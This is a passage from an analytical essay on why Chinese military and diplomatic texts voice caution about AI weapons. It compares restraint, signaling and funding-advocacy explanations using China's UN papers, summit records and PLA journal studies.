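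Other signals would also require China to give something up, for similar reasons. The PLA could publish the results that a drone must achieve before it enters service, or withdraw a weapon after an accident and explain why. China could also accept a ban on something it was building. A public promise can become such a signal if breaking it brings a penalty, though China tested an anti-satellite missile in 2007 despite its long campaign against weapons in space.

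Statements that are easy to make and hard to verify can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. A captain who announces that he will pass on the left is believable because he also wants to avoid a collision. But China benefits if Americans think its weapons programme is careful, whether or not it is, so Americans can't rely on a shared interest when they judge how well China tests weapons before fielding them.

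### The 2021 position paper

In December 2021 China's diplomats submitted a paper on military AI to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) asks countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It also calls for people to control "relevant weapon systems", be able to suspend them at any time, and bear final responsibility for them.

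The diplomats came closest to a fielding standard when they asked countries to "avoid the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". They also asked countries to keep improving the reliability of AI and their capacity to assess it, which is close to what a PLA tester might want. But they did not define "premature" or describe what the PLA does before it accepts a weapon. The paper addresses every recommendation to countries in general, so nobody could show that a particular Chinese weapon broke its terms.

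The paper ends with requests for developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and for governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and stop stretching the idea of national security. These requests have little to do with weapons, but a foreign ministry that was courting poorer states and objecting to American export controls would include them.

### A ban that needs five traits at once

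In 2022 China went further and proposed that states consider prohibiting some autonomous weapons by law. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the expert group that discusses these weapons under the same convention, divides them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

- It carries enough payload to kill.
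- No person intervenes in it or controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a legal instrument, modeled on the convention's protocol against blinding lasers, for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". *China's position on autonomous weapons* records that China had proposed the same five features in 2018. The 2022 paper describes the list as "not limited to" these five, which might suggest that a weapon with only some of them could also be unacceptable. But when Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality at that July's session, China's delegation insisted that the features must be taken together, according to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts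 persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*.

The requirement for all five leaves very little inside the ban. The table applies it to four imaginary weapons.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during task | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts radars alone and cannot be recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
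| Swarm that learns in battle and picks its targets, but an officer can recall it | Yes | Arguable | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drone that attacks anything warm and cannot be recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same drone, if it also rewrites its own targeting rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third weapon would kill soldiers, farmers and cattle alike, but China's definition would not cover it because the weapon's software stays the same. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so China would probably reply that no new ban is needed. The same reply applies to the fourth weapon, so everything the proposed ban covers is already illegal. No army would want such a weapon near its own troops anyway, so a state that promised to give it up would lose almost nothing.

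The rules for acceptable weapons matter more for testing. These weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of war. China also wanted them to be "secure, credible, reliable and manageable", but it named no measure of reliability and let each country choose its own safeguards according to its "national situation". The radar-hunting drone does not qualify as acceptable because nobody can recall it, but the ban does not cover it either, and the paper has no rule for weapons that fall between the two classes.

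The restraint reading can also explain the definition. Three of the five traits describe a loss of control: no human intervention, no way to stop the weapon, and behaviour that its makers did not foresee. A Party preoccupied with commanding its army would fear these most. China was also more willing to accept new law than some other powers. Acheson reports that at the same session Russia rejected any new restrictions and Britain thought existing law sufficient. But a sincere fear of runaway weapons and a wish to keep every useful weapon would both lead to this definition, so it does not help foreigners judge which motive China has.

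### Nuclear weapons and three summits

On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Biden met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary included a similar statement, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

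This statement is the most credible item in the diplomatic record, because neither leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Xi also made it himself, so reversing it later would embarrass him more than changing a working paper would. But it covers very little, because the two leaders did not mention the software that might warn a commander of incoming missiles, set up any way to check compliance, or discuss how either military tests conventional weapons.

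China has been less consistent at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which several governments organize outside the UN. China and more than 50 other states endorsed the non-binding "Call to Action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China opted out, according to a Reuters report that Ellis cites. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies.

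Only about a third of the countries at the Spanish summit agreed to the text on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of states that agreed, in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45. It includes Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Singapore, all of which China might want to reassure, and Pakistan, one of China's closest military partners.

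Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that the text called for human oversight of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training for operators. China had recommended nearly all of this in 2021. If it only wanted to look responsible, it could have signed without giving anything up and left the United States as the only great power there to refuse. The summits therefore do not fit the simplest signaling reading, in which Beijing endorses any harmless text that makes it look good.

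A more careful version of this argument does fit the evidence. The 2025 white paper objects to rules written by "certain country blocs" and favors universal ones under the UN, where China has more influence over the wording and more sympathetic listeners. A government that wants credit for caution on its own terms would decline a declaration written by others even if it agreed with most of it.

### The white paper and the UN in 2026

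The State Council, China's cabinet, published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its first white paper on arms control in two decades. In the section on military AI, the government insists on "human primacy", human control of "all relevant weapons systems" and final human responsibility. It denies taking part in any AI arms race and, in the same sentence, promises to keep advancing "military intelligence", which here appears to mean building AI into the armed forces.

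In the one phrase that bears on testing, the government "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism" for military AI. This may be an admission that no complete system existed in late 2025, advice to every country, or a loose description of something the PLA already has. The section does not explain what the system would check, who would run it or what would happen to a weapon that failed.

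Mokry found that all three of China's arms control white papers, from 1995, 2005 and 2025, promise never to take part in an arms race, though China's military power changed greatly over those thirty years. Because the promise stayed the same, it cannot help a foreigner predict what the PLA will build next. Mokry also judges that Beijing uses risk reduction and selective openness to "project responsibility without accepting symmetric constraints", and she leaves open whether its initiatives will change its behaviour.

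On the day China released the white paper, it also submitted its *Working paper* (2025) to the members of the conventional weapons convention. The working paper called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons and supported further discussion there, but did not repeat China's proposal for a ban. The omission may mean little, since the paper is mostly about landmines and the convention in general. The preference for this forum matters more, because the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

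States came closer to an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2026. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), so China did not block it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that the report contains "elements for an instrument". In October, a General Assembly committee approved a call to negotiate an instrument, with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

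Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the convention's review conference in November then gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed the weak result on opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, relaying *The Guardian*, reported that Russia had dragged out the talks. As long as others are certain to object, China can support rules in this forum without expecting to be bound by them. Its position will become more informative if Russia and the United States ever stop objecting.

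China puts its own resolutions to the full General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Korean service of China Radio International, a state broadcaster, reported that in December 2026 the Assembly again adopted, by an overwhelming margin, a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The Foreign Ministry used the occasion to condemn technological barriers. This is evidence that China seeks support from developing countries, but it has no bearing on how the PLA tests drones.

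### "Human primacy" on 11 March 2026

Jiang Bin's statement for the defence ministry, five weeks after the Spanish summit, has the timing most consistent with a signal to foreign audiences. A journalist had asked him about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang warned against letting AI influence war decisions too much and letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies, which he said would erode accountability and risk a "technological runaway". He also opposed using AI to seek absolute military dominance.

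Hardly any of this was new. China had opposed "absolute military advantage" in 2021 and had used "human primacy" in the white paper less than four months earlier. The white paper accuses "a certain country", meaning the United States, over missile defence and cyberattacks, but its section on military AI makes no such accusation. In March, American conduct gave Jiang a chance to restate the old principles as criticism of Washington and to present China as the careful power, just after Beijing had declined to endorse a text asking for human oversight.

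This does not prove that he was insincere. Spokesmen answer journalists' questions, and he would have given much the same reply if China firmly believed in human control. The original statement was in Chinese, as MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) notes, so its audience included Chinese readers, who also like criticism of the United States.

Jiang's omissions are more telling. He gave no example of a Chinese weapon that the PLA had held back, changed or tested longer because of these principles. He also kept the phrase "relevant weapon systems", which Chinese officials had used in 2021 and 2025 without explaining which weapons are relevant. A rule meant to bind the PLA would have to specify which weapons it covers.

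### Who reads the journals

The main objection to reading the caution as a signal to foreigners is that most cautionary writing never reaches foreign diplomats. Bresnick found his articles in a Chinese academic database, and Lim found his in the army's own newspaper. A government trying to win UN votes would be unlikely to rely on engineers writing in Chinese about adversarial samples, missing test standards and scarce underwater data. Their complaints also weaken deterrence, which a government signaling to rivals would want to protect.

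Supporters of the signaling reading reply that Chinese authors know foreigners read their work. Morris and his colleagues publish a monthly digest in English that gives the titles, authors, affiliations and abstracts of new Chinese military research. Their December 2025 issue included an article from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on how to judge an enemy's intentions from warning signs, and another, by civilian scholars, on AI weapons and the ethics of war. American analysts have based whole studies on such journals. A Chinese author, editor or censor could reasonably assume that anything interesting will reach analysts in Washington within weeks.

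Foreigners may find a message more persuasive if they believe they have overheard it than if they hear it in a speech. But to plant one, Beijing would need hundreds of engineers and officers in separate institutions to exaggerate the same faults for years, and it would mislead its own weapons designers in the process. Beijing can manage foreign readers much more easily through censorship, by keeping papers on failed trials out of open journals or moving them to classified ones. Concern about foreign readers therefore better explains what is missing from the open journals, perhaps including the complaints about testing that fade after 2022, than it explains the warnings that remain.

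The better reply is that official and specialist texts serve different purposes. Diplomats write about what all countries should do, mostly about human control, and admit no Chinese failing. Engineers and academy researchers write about data, algorithms and trials that do not yet work, for colleagues who have the same problems. *PLA Daily* combines the diplomats' insistence on human control with some of the engineers' complaints. Foreign analysts can therefore give the diplomatic papers almost no weight as a forecast of Chinese testing and still take the engineers seriously. An engineer who complains in Chinese that nobody has written a standard for testing intelligent weapons is probably not addressing foreign governments, though he may well be hoping for funding to write one.

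## The case that the caution is a bid for research money

According to the advocacy reading, Chinese research bodies and arms firms publish warnings about AI to win money, projects and standing. An engineer who writes that China has no standard for testing intelligent weapons, for example, may work at the institute that the PLA would pay to write one. On this reading, foreigners mostly learn from a warning what its author would like to work on next. They learn little about how well the PLA tests weapons before fielding them, because researchers need funding whether the testing is good or bad.

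A researcher seeking a grant has to persuade the funder that a problem is serious and that his team can solve it. So if the Chinese military's caution about AI is a bid for research money, authors who raise a problem should usually propose a remedy, and the remedy should be the kind of work their own institution does.

### How the money reaches researchers

The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission is responsible for promoting innovation in military technology. Bresnick writes that it used to belong to the PLA's General Armament Department and became a separate part of the Central Military Commission in the reforms that began in 2015. The reformers also told the Academy of Military Sciences to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting.

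State arms firms run their own research institutes and journals. In *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the American legal site Lawfare, Bresnick listed CASC and CASIC, two state aerospace groups, and AVIC, the state aircraft maker, among the managers of the journals he had read. An engineer can therefore publish a complaint in an arms firm's journal, and the journal's readers probably include people who award projects.

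Outsiders can see some of the purchases. CSET researchers found that nearly 350 of the 21,000 equipment contracts that PLA units and state defence firms published in 2020, about one in 60, concerned AI, according to Breaking Defense (2021). CSET has since collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two collections differ too much in scope to show how fast the buying grew.

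Much less is public about pre-research, the Chinese term for work on a technology before any weapon programme has adopted it. Institutes usually compete for this money through calls for projects, and the PLA doesn't publish the sensitive ones. The best evidence that the caution is a bid for research money would be a complaint in a journal, then a call for projects on the same problem, then an award to the author's institute, but foreign analysts can rarely see all three.

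In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University and two co-authors concluded that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, could revolutionize military decision-making. Their article is the most cited of the 140 in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, and its acknowledgements list funding from a joint military research fund and the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The same year Hu warned that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, "because war may not give you time". He already had a grant in the field he was describing as urgent, though he may well have been right.

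### Who wrote the 59 papers

PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 papers in Bresnick's sample and people in the arms industry wrote 16, so at least 36 papers, or 61 percent, came from institutions that depend on defence money. Academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight have no stated affiliation, two are by people at companies without clear defence links, and one is by researchers attached to government ministries. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals that the PLA, the arms industry or another state body manages.

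The National University of Defense Technology has the most authors, with 14. The Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering has six, and a data link laboratory of the state electronics group CETC has five. Four other institutions have four each, including the Dalian Naval Academy and a microelectronics institute in Xi'an. Nearly all of these bodies do technical research, and none of them commands troops in battle.

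The papers describe shortcomings such as poor data links and scarce computing hardware, which fits the view that their authors want research money. One is titled "Data Link 2.0: The Victory Maker of Intelligent War". But Bresnick's notes usually give an author's name without an employer, so his study doesn't show how many authors were describing problems in their own field. The view also fits the 12 civilian academics less well, because some of them write about law or strategic stability, which a weapons office has little reason to fund.

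### Complaints and their remedies

Between them, the authors ask for four main kinds of help with testing: standards for evaluating drone swarms, teams of people and machines, and other intelligent systems; shared datasets for testing missiles that use AI; better ways to simulate algorithms and weapons; and dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment. Each request would create years of work for researchers, who would draft the standards, collect and label the data, write the simulators or run the sites.

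The table pairs five complaints from the sample with remedies the same authors propose. The last column is an inference from the remedy, since the authors don't ask for money for themselves by name.

| Complaint | Remedy from the same authors | Who would probably be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sensors are far worse than the best foreign ones | State funding for firms that develop sensor materials and chips | Firms in the author's own industry |
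| Work on standards for intelligent weapons has barely begun | Research on shared standards for deep learning, data and networks | Institutes that draft standards |
| Machine learning is hard to explain | Standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI | Institutes that collect and label data |
| China has no recent combat data, and simulations are slow and expensive | Methods that learn from few labeled examples | AI laboratories |
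| Some military data exists only on paper | Partnerships with commercial data firms | Firms outside the PLA |

The complaint about sensors is the clearest bid for money. Guo Yuansheng, who made it, was vice chairman of a trade body, the China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance. He wrote that foreign producers had such a long lead that Chinese firms struggled to enter the market, and that the trade dispute with the United States would make it "impossible" to obtain the best technology abroad. He therefore wanted an industrial policy to fund companies working on semiconductors, ceramics, polymers and optical fibres.

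The paper from the Dalian Naval Academy is harder to explain as a bid for research money. It criticizes the navy's own record-keeping and suggests that commercial firms could process the data more cheaply, which would send the money elsewhere. Another paper recommends that everyone who helps build an intelligent weapon, from device makers to network suppliers, test their products rigorously before connecting them. This would cost suppliers money unless the PLA paid for the extra trials.

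Some complaints are about problems with no obvious remedy. A grant could pay for more trials, but it could not make it possible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. The two clearest pleas for patience in the journals, by Ma Zhixuan in 2021 and by Li Hao and Du Yanbo in 2022, both appeared in the magazine *Military Digest*, and urging the PLA to adopt AI more carefully seems an unlikely way to raise money for AI.

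Bresnick counted recommendations as complaints even when they named no fault, which may also make his sample look more like a collection of funding bids than it is. The table avoids this problem because each author in it stated both a fault and a remedy, but its five pairs are only a small part of the sample.

### "China is behind" as a reason to spend

Most of the writers Bresnick sampled think that the United States leads China in military AI. Two at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military use of AI was "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. The claim is still useful to make to a funder, because it lets researchers present their request as a matter of national survival without blaming anyone in the PLA.

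Wang Li, who worked at CETC, made the argument most directly in 2017. Wang wrote that the world's military powers, led by the United States, were trying to widen their lead in AI and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Wang concluded that China urgently had to catch up and "vigorously develop" research on military uses of AI. CETC would do some of this research. *The US Factor* found that such comparisons often led Chinese authors to call for more state support, and that some of them thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use.

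The pattern was already common by 2020, when Bresnick's sample begins. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, arms engineers and academics. The writers often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment in AI and intelligent weapons. They also tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The study compares this to the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that Americans feared during the Cold War but that turned out not to exist.

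One would expect people who want a bigger budget to exaggerate a rival's strength. But the exaggeration could also be an honest mistake, since Chinese engineers learn about American weapons largely from announcements by Americans who want budgets too. A research grant would also do little to fix some of the obstacles in the 2020 study, such as soldiers' poor technical skills.

American firms also argue for more funding, but they do it by pointing to China's strength rather than its weaknesses. In the podcast with McBrien, Bresnick recalled hearing from people in defence AI start-ups that China would soon overtake the United States unless the Pentagon spent much more. He thought they might be partly right, but much of their evidence was that China was spending a lot, which is different from making progress. Anyone who discounts Chinese complaints because the people making them want money should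 discount these claims for the same reason.

Appeals of this kind have not always worked. The oldest article in *The US Factor*, written by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, is about computer systems that help commanders make decisions. It pointed to rapid American progress and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". The Chinese defence community took little interest in military AI until about 2015. Interest revived after the United States announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and rose again after AlphaGo's victories. The appeal succeeded once these events had alarmed the leadership, and in July 2017 China's cabinet published a national AI plan that covered defence.

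### The "chokepoint" articles of 2018

A civilian case helps show what published complaints can achieve. Between April and July 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, the official newspaper of China's science ministry, ran 35 articles, each on a technology that China had to import. CSET notes in its study of the series that Chinese policymakers had long worried in official documents about foreign control of "key and core technologies", but had seldom specified which technologies or which foreigners.

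The articles relied partly on experts with a stake in the subject. According to CSET's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, the article on lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, quoted He Rongming, general manager of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). SMEE was trying to build a rival to the machines of ASML, the Dutch market leader, so its general manager stood to gain a lot from a public campaign about China's lag in lithography. The newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, argued that Chinese science was much further behind than propaganda suggested. His argument set off a fierce dispute between "patriots and rationalists", according to China Policy's *Don't believe the hype*.

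Officials did take up the subject. The Asymmetric's *Checking China Chokeholds Chokepoints* reports that China's main science funding body started an emergency project on the "chokepoint problem" and that the government set up a national system to protect its technology firms. In September 2020 Xi told scientists that China relied on imports for "some critical devices, components, and raw materials". The Education Ministry issued its own summary of the series, which CSET translated as *35 Key Stranglehold Technologies*. In May 2022 Murdick (2022) told American senators in *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that China was using "every means available" to close its gaps.

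It is much less certain that the articles caused any of this. The term "core technologies" had been prominent in Chinese policy since a 2006 science plan, according to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024). The Asymmetric treats the list of 35 as one part of Beijing's response to foreign restrictions that had, at least temporarily, crippled two leading Chinese technology firms. Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* dates the real momentum behind self-reliance to the American campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, whose finance chief was arrested in Canada in December 2018. The state newspaper was probably publicizing a problem that the government already wanted to spend money on.

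Cautionary writing about AI weapons may appear for the same reason. If editors let authors admit a weakness when the state is ready to fund a fix, a run of complaints about testing predicts research projects better than it predicts delays to weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2018 articles appeared in a newspaper for the general public, while most complaints about testing appear in specialist journals.

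He Rongming's interest in the outcome did not make the diagnosis wrong. Long after the series, analysts whom CSET quotes in *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* found SMEE still far behind ASML and Nikon, with lithography still "the critical chokepoint". Yet chipmakers did not wait for SMEE to catch up, and by April 2026 they were starting to make chips close to the world's best on older lithography machines, according to Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) in *The Lithography Loophole*. The PLA could likewise field what it has while researchers work on the gaps.

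New research does not always reach the people who need it, either. CSET found from the articles that breakthroughs at Chinese universities and institutes often failed to find commercial uses, and that many Chinese firms kept buying foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. An academy could likewise develop a method for testing drones that no programme office adopts.

### What money for testing could change

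People with no stake in Chinese research budgets have reached similar conclusions about the PLA. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* reports that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones think it is still far from any revolutionary use of AI. The complaints can therefore be both self-interested and broadly accurate. An author's motive is a reason to look for other evidence, especially about how large a problem is.

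The money could also improve the weapons, even if the researchers who asked for it only wanted to keep their laboratories open. Suppose three firms offer target-recognition software for the same missile, and each reports 95 percent accuracy on images it chose itself. The PLA then pays an institute to build a shared test set that includes jamming, decoys and bad weather, and keeps it secret from the firms. On this set the products score 90, 70 and 50 percent. The PLA can now identify and refuse the two weaker products, which it could not do using the firms' own figures, and this makes a higher fielding standard possible.

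But the buyer would decide whether to apply it. If the firm that scored 50 percent is the only one ready to deliver, a programme office under pressure may accept its software anyway, and the institute can only report the score. None of the requests Bresnick describes would give testers the power to reject a weapon, so an engineer who finds a fault in a seeker may have no say over when it enters service.

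Arms firms profit from research into a weapon's faults and from selling the weapon, but they lose money if an independent tester rejects it. This gives them good reason to ask for standards that their own institutes will help write, and little reason to ask for strict independent testing. Researchers at PLA academies don't sell weapons, so their requests for better trials deserve somewhat more trust, although their projects may depend on the same programme offices as the firms.

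The PLA can also pay for research on testing while it buys weapons quickly. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) describes the PLA's "embrace of prototyping and rapid acquisition timelines". If the two efforts run side by side, the PLA can fund researchers' projects and supply commanders with weapons without raising its standard for fielding them.

A bid for research money explains the caution in *PLA Daily* less well than the caution in the journals. Laboratories don't win contracts from a rule that a human commander must make the final decision, and officers in an air defence brigade don't depend on research grants. The newspaper's warnings about flattering chatbots could support a request for better software, but its insistence on human command needs another explanation.

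Even in the journals, honest concern is hard to distinguish from fundraising because criticizing the PLA is risky. Blaming immature algorithms or scarce data, or recommending more research, is much safer than naming a failed weapon. A tester who has watched a drone attack the wrong vehicle may therefore write only that target recognition needs better test data, and a colleague who has seen no failures but needs a new project can write the same thing.

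## How to tell the three readings apart

The wording of a request for better test data doesn't show why the writer made it, and one writer can have several motives. A researcher at a PLA university may distrust a drone's target recognition, want a grant to improve it, and know that analysts in Washington will read his article. The restraint, signaling and advocacy readings can therefore all be true, of different authors or of the same one.

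An observation helps tell the three readings apart only to the extent that it is more likely under one than another. Chinese enthusiasm for AI weapons, for example, doesn't help, because all three readings predict it.

### What each reading predicts

| What to look at | Restraint | Signaling | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and venue | Chinese, in texts that officers read and in internal rules | English or official translation, at the UN and in press briefings | Chinese, in journals that project offices and arms firms read |
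| Timing | After accidents, failed trials and foreign wars | Around summits, UN sessions and quarrels with Washington | Before five-year plans and calls for projects |
| Demands | A measurable requirement, and someone with the power to refuse a weapon | Principles for all countries, with the main terms undefined | A dataset, standard or test site that the author's institute could build |
| As AI improves | Caution relaxes once trials show that a fault has gone | The wording stays the same | Authors move on to the next gap |
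| Fielding too early | Programmes slip, and someone loses a post for skipping trials | No delays | No delays, but more research projects |

Venue is the easiest of these to check, but it separates the readings less cleanly than it seems to. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, warned that many officers who take part in public debate belong to the PLA's political warfare and propaganda community, are not warfighting specialists, and write to shape opinion of the PLA or to strengthen deterrence. An article in Chinese by a serving officer is therefore good evidence against signaling only if the reader knows the officer's job.

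Bresnick argues that the authors in his sample were unlikely to misrepresent technology on purpose because they were writing mainly for other Chinese experts. This is a good reason to doubt that they were signaling, but they could still have been fundraising, since people who award projects probably read the journals too.

Yearly totals can't show timing. Lim gives figures for 2018 and 2025, which don't show whether *PLA Daily* printed more about human command in the weeks around the Lima meeting of November 2024 or the Spanish summit of February 2026. He offers his article-level counts on request, so another researcher could check. If the caution was a bid for money, it should have peaked while officials were drafting China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which began in March 2021. Bresnick's data cover three years on either side of that date, but he reports them together, so they can't show such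 a peak.

Chinese military writing may also follow the Party's internal campaigns, a pattern that none of the three readings predicts. Lim found the phrase "data fabrication" six times in *PLA Daily* in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, just after the Commission had issued disciplinary rules against fabricated training results. Most likely, editors took up a problem that the leadership had condemned. If so, a sudden run of articles about testing might mean that the Commission had issued an order on testing, and that order would be better evidence of restraint than the articles.

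Three invented sentences show how the demands differ. The first is a requirement that a tester could use to fail a weapon: "The navy will not accept a seeker that mistakes a merchant ship for a warship more than once in a hundred trials in rough seas." The second commits nobody to anything: "All countries should ensure that intelligent weapons are reliable." The third proposes a project: "China urgently needs a shared set of ship images taken in rough seas." Sentences like the first are rare in open Chinese writing, but that is weak evidence that China lacks such requirements, since armies usually keep their pass marks secret.

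The prediction about better AI already has some evidence. Chinese authors complained of "weak" AI in 2020 to 2022, of hallucinations in 2025 and of sycophancy in 2026. That looks like advocates finding a new problem whenever an old one fades, but language models brought new faults that an honest tester would also write about. A sharper test is whether authors ever declare a problem solved. An officer who wants working weapons should at some point write that target recognition in clutter now passes its trials and is ready for units, while a researcher whose laboratory is funded to work on the problem has little reason to say so.

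*PLA Daily*, by contrast, has kept insisting on human command. A 2018 article called the human the "leading factor" in war, and after eight years of rapid progress in AI the newspaper still says the final decision belongs to commanders. Signaling predicts that this position will not change. So does the Party's wish for control, because better software does not make a machine answerable to the Party. Only the professional motive, the wish for weapons that work, predicts that the caution will fade as the technology improves.

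Outsiders need some idea of how good the PLA's AI is to know when officers' caution should fade. Nouwens suggests using civilian decision-making software in China as a proxy for the PLA's progress towards AI-enabled command. If that software became dependable and Chinese officers kept describing military versions as cautiously as before, it would be harder to believe that reliability was their main concern.

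Evidence that the PLA delays weapons or punishes haste would best distinguish the three readings, and there is very little. The Commission's rules against fabricated results come close, but an officer can obey them and still accept a weapon after too few trials. The purges may even have encouraged haste. Lim reports that some analysts think Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization before they were purged, though he considers the reasons for the purge uncertain. If the two generals had been urging patience, other officers will have concluded that hurrying is safer.

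### What the texts leave out

Censorship hides the evidence for some readings more than others. A censor has no reason to cut a call for human control or a request for better data, but he has good reason to cut an officer's statement that a particular missile failed its trials and should not be fielded yet. The open record would therefore contain little of the best evidence for restraint even if the PLA were very strict about testing.

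The newspaper articles Lim examined raise a similar problem. None of them connects the purges with bad data, and Lim says open sources cannot show whether the institution has missed the connection or only forbids its authors to print it. He argues that even a ban would do harm, because officers cannot debate or correct a problem in print if they cannot name it there. They might still debate and correct the problem in classified channels, so the connection's absence from the newspaper is weak evidence about what testers discuss at work.

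None of the paired search terms in Bresnick's appendix includes a word for testing, reliability or standards. He found complaints about testing only in articles that also matched terms such as "weapon" or "deterrence", so nobody can estimate from his sample how common these complaints are in Chinese military writing as a whole. The appendix also prints the Chinese word for "deterrence" where the English column has "nuclear weapons". This is probably a copying error, and his search for "weapon" together with "artificial intelligence" should have caught most of the articles that a search for "nuclear weapons" would have found.

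Much of the caution also comes from studying other militaries. Bresnick sorts his 59 papers into seven groups, one of which covers how other militaries, mostly the American, have developed particular systems. Some PLA-affiliated authors cited a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to show that advanced forces are vulnerable to such attacks. Others learned the need for compatible systems from American difficulties in getting unmanned systems to work together.

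Metcalf takes such borrowing as a sign of hidden concern, but we would expect it under all three readings. A worried researcher can voice concern through a foreign author's words, a fundraiser can cite American programmes to show what China lacks, and a diplomat can use vocabulary that foreigners already know to sound responsible. It is safer to record, as Bresnick does, whether an author describes a problem as Chinese or as common to all militaries. A complaint about China's own test standards is evidence about the PLA, while a general remark that neural networks are fragile may only show that the author reads widely.

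Even a plain statement about the PLA may be hard to interpret. Mattis notes that PLA publications often do not distinguish the capabilities and doctrine the PLA has from those it wants, for example on joint operations. "The commander makes the final decision" could therefore describe current practice, a plan or a hope. He also considers most published views on tactics to be opinions, not statements of what the PLA intends. In another essay, he describes a Chinese publishing landscape full of "deliberately distortive voices" that serve political purposes.

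Secrecy about Chinese weapons is increasing. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes rules on military information that China's internet regulator released in February 2025. The banned subjects include the development and testing of weapons systems that the PLA has not officially disclosed. The rules came too late to explain why complaints about testing became scarce after 2022, but they overlap with the last months of the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed. They also make any future silence about trials nearly useless as evidence.

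*China Military Science*, one of the two most authoritative journals of the Academy of Military Sciences, also appears to have stopped public distribution, and the PLA withdrew access to its air force and navy newspapers several years ago. Morris, who also edits the *PLA Watch* newsletter, calls even the PLA's doctrinal textbooks "guideposts, not predictors" of what it will do.

Authors write more freely about less important systems. Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI and says the PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets. Procurement notices don't solve this problem, because those CSET collected include no major weapons systems and are no longer online for others to check.

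### A worked example

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how far such evidence can move a forecast. The probabilities are rough judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. A "strict standard" here means that in peacetime the PLA requires an AI weapon to pass realistic trials, including jamming and deception, before it enters service.

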